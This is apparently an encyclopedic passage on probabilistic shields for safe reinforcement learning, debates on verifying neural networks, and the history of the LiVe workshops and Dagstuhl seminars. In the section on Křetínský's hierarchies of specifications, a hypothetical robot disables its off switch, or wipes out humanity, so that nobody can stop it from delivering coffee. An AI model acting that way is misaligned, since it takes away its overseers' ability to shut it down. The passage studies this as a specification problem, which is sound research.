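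The exact form of the rule makes a large difference. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018), a later version of the paper, compares the probabilities of an accident instead. In the first situation these are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.40. The new rule permits an action if δ times its accident probability is no higher than the lowest one available. With δ at 0.9, the second action gives 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, which is more than 0.01, so the shield now blocks it as well. For the same δ, the old rule permitted an accident probability of up to almost 0.11, while the new rule permits only about 0.011.

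The later version has experiments with Pac-Man and forklifts in a warehouse. The researchers observed how the ghosts and the other forklifts moved in small layouts and estimated probabilities from this. They also left out of the model everything that does not affect safety, such as which dots Pac-Man has eaten. For the classic maze this reduced the model from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹², and the shield looked only ten steps ahead. The table shows the share of successful runs during training, which lasted 300 games for Pac-Man.

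| Setting | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, 9 × 7 maze, one ghost | 4% | 84% |
| Pac-Man, 17 × 6 maze, two ghosts | 4% | 40% |
| Pac-Man, 17 × 10 maze, three ghosts | 1% | 7% |
| Pac-Man, 27 × 25 maze, four ghosts | 0% | 0% |
| Warehouse, eight crossings shielded | 16% | 71% |

With three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead is not enough to keep the agent from being surrounded, though the shield still raised the average score. Computing the shield for the largest maze took over five hours on a single processor core. The comparison also favours the shielded agent, because the shield used a model of the ghosts to plan ahead, while the unshielded agent's only inputs were the distance to the nearest dot and whether a ghost was very close.

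### Why safe steps can add up to an unsafe run

A probabilistic shield evaluates each action on the assumption that the agent will act safely from then on, but nothing forces the agent to do so. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), a review by some of the method's inventors, gives a four-step example. At each step the agent can take action A, which is safe, or action B, which causes an accident with probability 0.1. The specification allows a total accident probability of 0.1. The shield permits B at every step because the agent could still choose A for the rest of the run. An agent that takes B every time has an accident with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

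In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that no remedy is perfect, including the obvious one of tracking the risk already taken. Suppose that a fair coin sends the agent to room 1 or room 2, that each room offers a safe action and a fatal one, and that the specification allows an accident probability of 0.5. A strategy that takes the fatal action in only one of the rooms just meets the specification, whichever room it is. A strategy that takes the fatal action in both rooms always ends in an accident.

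When the agent chooses the fatal action in room 1, whether the shield should block it depends on what the agent would have done in room 2, which the shield cannot observe. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with a strategy that meets the specification. If it permits the action in both rooms, it allows a strategy that makes disaster certain. Shields without probabilities avoid this problem because they can guarantee safety and still permit every safe strategy.

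Heck and colleagues therefore keep the safety guarantee and give up some of the agent's freedom. Their shield might permit the fatal action in room 1 and always block it in room 2. It starts by permitting only the safest actions. After each run, it checks the choices the agent tried to make and adds those that keep the worst-case total within the limit. It must not be updated during a run, because that can let unsafe strategies through. In their experiments, these shields were safe and much more permissive than the other safe ones, but they may need many recorded choices to become that permissive.

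### The need for a correct model

All these guarantees apply only to the model. Könighofer and colleagues treat this as the main condition on shielding, because a shield cannot protect against a safety risk that the model leaves out. They mention perception in particular. A shield can keep a drone out of every state marked "collision", but it cannot ensure that the drone's vision system recognises an obstacle. Emergency braking also depends on perception, so a shielded car would still need the kind of search that Seshia described.

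Model size is another limit. Current shielding methods can handle environments with billions of states, according to Könighofer and colleagues, but real applications may need far more. Early work on shields mostly dealt with computer games, and applications to robots and autonomous driving are more recent.

The review also describes an experiment on how strict a shield should be. A simulated drone delivers a package between buildings, and in each cell of the map the wind pushes it off course with probability 0.05. The researchers tried shields that allowed a risk of 0, 0.03 or 0.05 over the next 20 steps. Stricter shields led to fewer collisions during training, but the drone learned fastest and earned the highest rewards with the two shields that allowed some risk. It settled on a narrow, dangerous route when it had no shield, and flew all the way around the buildings with the zero-risk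 shield.

If the probabilities are uncertain, one can replace each with an interval. Suppose trials of the delivery robot put its risk of falling in the short corridor between 0.07 and 0.13, with a best estimate of 0.10. A shield with a limit of 0.12 would permit the corridor based on the best estimate but block it based on the worst case. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the worst case for agents that learn from existing records instead of their own trials. Its guarantee holds with high probability, but the shield does not account for risks already taken, so risks can still add up over a run. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also computes shields from interval models. If no action is safe enough, its shield permits the safest action and those nearly as safe.

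Intervals help when a model's numbers are uncertain, but not when the model has no state for a hazard, such as a second staircase that nobody told the robot's designers about.

### When nobody can write the specification

Martin Leucker, a formal methods researcher at the University of Lübeck, raised a more basic objection in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks?* (2020). He argued that people use machine learning mainly for tasks they cannot specify, so there is no specification to check the network against. If engineers could state exactly which pictures show a pedestrian, they could program the test directly instead of training a network.

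Swarat Chaudhuri, who works on program verification and machine learning, also doubted whether verification would work, since modern networks may be too large to verify. He saw little reason to expect a network to have a property that played no part in its training, and if the network lacks the property, even the best possible verifier can only show that it does.

Seshia's braking example answers part of Leucker's objection. Although the network has no specification, the car's specification is enough to tell the network's serious mistakes from harmless ones. But proving that the car keeps its distance would still require knowing how often, and in which situations, the network fails to detect an obstacle, and the search in the simulator does not provide that information.

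Chaudhuri's doubt about size applies much more to proofs about networks than to shields, because the computation a shield requires depends on the environment model and not on the size of the agent's network. His doubt about training is a good argument for making the property part of the training, as Dvijotham's group and Seshia's both did in 2018. It also explains why checking a finished network often ends with a counterexample.

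Seshia's answer works best for machines that move, because collisions and distances are measurable. In 2024 Sydney Katz of Stanford University described specifying properties for image and language inputs as an open problem. Robustness to small pixel changes can be defined precisely, but it covers only a small part of what people expect from a vision system. Language has no obvious counterpart to ε, because inserting the word "not" barely changes a sentence but should often reverse the answer, while a complete paraphrase should leave the answer the same.

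## How the research community developed from 2017 to 2026

Learning in Verification (LiVe), a regular workshop, first met in Uppsala on 29 April 2017, eleven months before the Dagstuhl seminar. It takes place in spring alongside ETAPS, a group of European conferences on programming and verification. The workshop's web pages for 2018, 2024 and 2026 list Křetínský as the organiser.

### The LiVe workshops

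LiVe has no formal proceedings. Speakers submit an abstract of at most two pages and may present work that has already appeared elsewhere. A European research network on game theory paid for the invited talks in 2018, according to that year's call.

| Edition | Date and place | Invited speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 April 2017, Uppsala | Kim Guldstrand Larsen |
| 2 | 20 April 2018, Thessaloniki | Guy Katz, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham |
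| 3 | 6 April 2019, Prague | Bettina Könighofer, Kristian Kersting |
| 4 and 5 | 27 March 2021, online | Martin Vechev, Matthew Mirman |
| 6 | 2 April 2022, Munich | Armando Tacchella |
| 7 | 22 April 2023, Paris | Thiago Simão |
| 8 | 6 April 2024, Luxembourg | Bernhard Steffen |
| 9 | 3 May 2025, Hamilton, Canada | Simon Jantsch |
| 10 | 12 April 2026, Turin | Panel discussion |

Larsen and Dvijotham attended the Dagstuhl seminar. Four weeks later, Dvijotham spoke in Thessaloniki about verifying neural networks. None of the invited speakers from 2019 to 2025 had been at the seminar, but its participants continued to present their own work at the workshop. ETAPS's programme for 2019 lists a talk by Nils Jansen about using counterexamples to improve strategies based on neural networks, and another by Daniel Neider. Siemens and Audi each sent a speaker that year. In 2024, LiVe's programme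 included eleven contributed talks. Five of the seminar's participants (Křetínský, Junges, Katoen, Pérez and Raskin) were authors on six of these between them, and Křetínský was an author on three.

The tenth workshop was much smaller. ETAPS's *Programme* for April 2026 lists only a one-hour panel on the new roles of specifications, models and automatic controller construction "in the AI age". Křetínský moderated it, and the panellists were Bernhard Beckert, Martin Leucker and Luca Bortolussi, who had attended the 2018 seminar.

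Lack of interest in the subject is unlikely to be the reason. Other ETAPS workshops on the same weekend had talks on combining language models with model checking, robustness certificates for neural networks, and AI-based control of underwater robots. In 2017 researchers needed a special workshop to present such work to a verification audience, but by 2026 they could present it at several others.

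### The 2024 seminar and the turn to robotics

Jansen and Křetínský returned to Dagstuhl as organisers from 1 to 6 September 2024, with Mykel Kochenderfer of Stanford University and Jana Tumova. Jansen had moved to Bochum and Křetínský to Masaryk University in Brno. In Schloss Dagstuhl's report on Seminar 24361, "Artificial Intelligence and Formal Methods Join Forces for Reliable Autonomy", the organisers call Seminar 18121 its predecessor and describe that earlier meeting as mainly theoretical. The 2024 seminar broadened the scope to AI and formal methods generally but concentrated on one application, robots that work in the real world.

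In the motivation text on Schloss Dagstuhl's page for the seminar, the organisers wrote that there were already many funded projects and publications on AI and formal methods, but that "a practical stance toward reliable autonomy" was missing. Robots also combine difficulties that different fields had studied separately, such as uncertainty, safety and continuous motion. For some tasks, such as handling objects through repeated contact, engineers often cannot write down a mathematical model, which is a serious obstacle because model checking starts from one.

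The first half of the week included five tutorials. Wendelin Böhmer spoke on reinforcement learning with learned models, Sebastian Junges on probabilistic verification, and Georgia Chalvatzaki on robot learning. Michaela Klauck described how Bosch uses formal methods. In one project, her team automatically generated a formal model from the code of a self-driving car's behaviour planner so that they could apply model checking during development. She also reported that recurring problems still often keep formal methods out of industrial practice.

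Lars Lindemann's tutorial covered conformal prediction, a statistical method that bounds a predictor's error without analysing how the predictor works. Suppose a robot predicts where pedestrians will be in one second. Its designers record the prediction errors for 99 pedestrians, and the 95th smallest is 0.8 metres. If the next pedestrian is comparable to the recorded ones, the error will be at most 0.8 metres with probability at least 95/100. A planner can then keep that much extra distance. The bound can fail if the robot moves to a place where people walk differently, and Lindemann discussed how to deal with such changes.

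In the second half of the week, participants split into eight working groups on models of human behaviour, reinforcement learning with models and programs, planning with incomplete observations, robust MDPs (which allow for uncertain probabilities), hierarchies of specifications, monitoring during operation, reliability, and explainability. The groups on human behaviour and robust MDPs covered topics close to two of the 2018 organisers' original questions, on human feedback and on keeping guarantees valid as new data arrive.

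One group of eleven people worked on robots that steer directly from camera images, which have too many pixels for standard verification tools. They proposed training an encoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and separates what matters for control from distractions such as lighting. They would use conformal prediction to measure how much the distractions still affect those numbers. They would then learn a small model of the robot's behaviour, which existing tools can verify. The group produced a research plan and reported no experiments. Any proof would depend on the encoder, because an obstacle it fails to represent would be missing from the small model.

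Of the 37 participants in 2024, only Jansen, Junges, Křetínský and Tumova had attended in 2018, and all four were organisers or tutorial speakers. The industrial participants came from DeepMind, Google and Microsoft in 2018, and from Bosch and Toyota in 2024. This change fits the turn to robotics, but nobody came in 2024 from the companies that were building the largest neural networks.

The organisers wrote that the 2018 seminar was meant to let two communities discover common interests. For the 2024 seminar, they chose mostly people who already published in several of the fields concerned.

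### Křetínský's hierarchies of specifications

Leucker's objection to verifying neural networks was about tasks that nobody can specify, while Křetínský's short note in the 2024 report is about tasks that seem easy to specify but have unstated requirements. His main example is a robot told to fetch a cup of coffee. To make sure it succeeds, the robot wipes out humanity so that nobody can switch it off. People cared more about being able to switch the robot off than about the coffee, but this was not in the specification. Křetínský calls this the Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold.

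He also gives the everyday example of a robot sent to find an empty lecture hall, where reporting the result matters even more than the search. In another example, a robot has to check whether Nick is in his office and ready for lunch, but meets him in the corridor in the middle of an important discussion. Whether it should keep quiet depends on the context.

Křetínský suggests arranging specifications in an explicit hierarchy and asks what it should mean. It could be a strict ranking, in which a lower requirement counts only when the higher ones are equally well satisfied, or it could allow trade-offs. An example shows why the choice is hard. Suppose that people switch the robot off on 5% of its trips and that it otherwise always delivers. The coffee then arrives with probability 0.95 if the robot leaves the switch alone and with probability 1 if it disables the switch, so an algorithm that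 considers only the coffee will disable it.

- **Strict ranking.** The algorithm first maximises the probability that the switch keeps working, and the robot leaves it alone. But suppose that carrying coffee creates a one-in-a-million risk of spilling it on the switch. The robot then never fetches any coffee, because the smallest loss on the higher requirement outweighs any gain on the lower one.
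- **Trade-off.** The algorithm maximises P(coffee) + *w* · P(switch works). With *w* = 0.2, it ignores the tiny risk of a spill and leaves the switch alone, since disabling it would gain 0.05 and lose 0.2. In a building where people stop the robot on 30% of its trips, however, disabling the switch gains 0.3, and the robot does it.

Křetínský also asks who should supply the requirements. A robot could learn some from its users' preferences, engineers could build in others, and some could be legally binding and checked by a certification authority. This question is a specific example of the social and legal issues that the 2018 list of challenges had included without explanation.

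His last question is how to compute strategies for a whole hierarchy efficiently. He mentions installing an off button in the hardware, which would simplify the rest of the computation. This solves only part of the problem, because the button stops the robot only if somebody presses it, and in the coffee example nobody is left to do so.

The note records a discussion and has no formal definitions, algorithm or experiments. Some other talks at the seminar dealt with parts of the problem. Ruya Karagulle and her co-authors presented a method that learns a passenger's driving preferences from pairwise comparisons while ensuring that the car obeys given traffic rules. They tested it in two small studies with people in simulated traffic. Stephen Smith of the University of Waterloo asked whether planning under risk should use fixed safety limits or methods that show the whole trade-off.

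### What came out of the 2018 meeting

Weeks after the seminar, three of its participants, Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin, published *Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints* (2018). The paper studies an agent that must earn a high average reward while satisfying a temporal logic specification. The agent knows which transitions are possible and a lower bound on their probabilities, but must learn the probabilities themselves and the rewards.

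If the specification only forbids unsafe states, a shield can remove the dangerous actions before learning starts. This does not work for a requirement like "visit the charging station again and again", because no single action violates it. The agent has to meet the requirement while it learns. In a simple case, it tries two actions until it has good estimates of their rewards, then takes the one with the higher reward *K* times and the required one once, and repeats this forever. If the rewards are 1 and 0, *K* = 99 gives an average of 0.99. The paper proves that, in an MDP consisting of a single end component, a finite-memory strategy can satisfy such a specification with probability 1 and, with a probability as close to 1 as the user likes, come as close as desired to the best average reward.

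The paper is the kind of work the seminar's organisers wanted, but the seminar probably did not lead to it. A month is very little time to produce such a set of proofs. The funding note lists five grants, including one for a project called "Verifying Learning Artificial Intelligence Systems", but does not mention Dagstuhl. The shield paper that Jansen, Bloem and others published in July 2018 does not mention the seminar either.

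Schloss Dagstuhl asks authors to acknowledge a seminar by title and number if a paper benefited from it. Its list of such papers has none for Seminar 18121, so the main evidence that the seminar had an effect is the organisers' statement that the 2024 seminar built on collaborations from 2018. The organisers are in a good position to know, but they wrote the statement to explain why a second seminar was worth holding.

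Some participants continued to work together. In 2024 Maris Galesloot presented research on planning under uncertainty whose co-authors included Jansen, Junges and Ufuk Topcu, who had all attended the 2018 seminar. This does not show that they met there, because people invited to the same seminar often know each other already.

### How far machine learning researchers joined in

According to Schloss Dagstuhl, the organisers of its 2017 seminar on machine learning and formal methods wrote that the two communities had "rarely intersected". In *Machine Learning and Logical Reasoning*, the report on a July 2022 Dagstuhl seminar, the organisers Bardin, Jha and Ganesh similarly wrote that researchers in logic and machine learning "rarely talk to each other". Hasuo, Johnsen and Leucker also described research on their subject as fragmented in *Formal Methods for Trustworthy AI-based Autonomous Systems*.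 They organised a meeting on it in October 2023 at Shonan, a Japanese centre for similar seminars, where two participants from the 2018 seminar, Sanjit Seshia and Erika Ábrahám, gave tutorials.

People who organise a meeting to bring two fields together have a reason to stress the gap between them. Caterina Urban, who develops verification methods for neural networks, made a more specific criticism in a 2024 talk, *Formal Methods for Machine Learning*. Urban said that the verification of machine learning had quickly become popular among formal methods researchers, but that much of the work had gone ahead with minimal dialogue with the machine learning community, which often undervalued it. This is one expert's judgement, but the history of the meetings supports it. LiVe has always taken place alongside a conference where verification researchers meet, and the AI companies were absent from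 the 2024 seminar.

Most of the newer venues are also on the formal methods side. The Symposium on AI Verification was first held in Montreal in July 2024, alongside a leading verification conference. OVERLAY (2025), the seventh edition of a workshop on AI and formal verification, opened its research programme with a paper on shields for several agents by Larsen, Christian Schilling and a colleague. All three work in Aalborg, and Larsen attended the 2018 seminar and Schilling the one in 2024. The preface of FMCAD (2026), an established formal methods conference, explicitly includes both verifying AI systems and using AI in formal methods. Dagstuhl's page for the 2024 seminar lists no successor, but in February 2025 Dagstuhl hosted another seminar on logic and machine learning, where Urban gave an introduction to verifying neural networks.

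In April 2026, the workshop *VerifAI-2* (Lee, Shah and colleagues, 2026) brought AI verification to ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, for a full day of talks. Armando Solar-Lezama, who had attended the 2017 and 2018 Dagstuhl seminars, was one of its six organizers.
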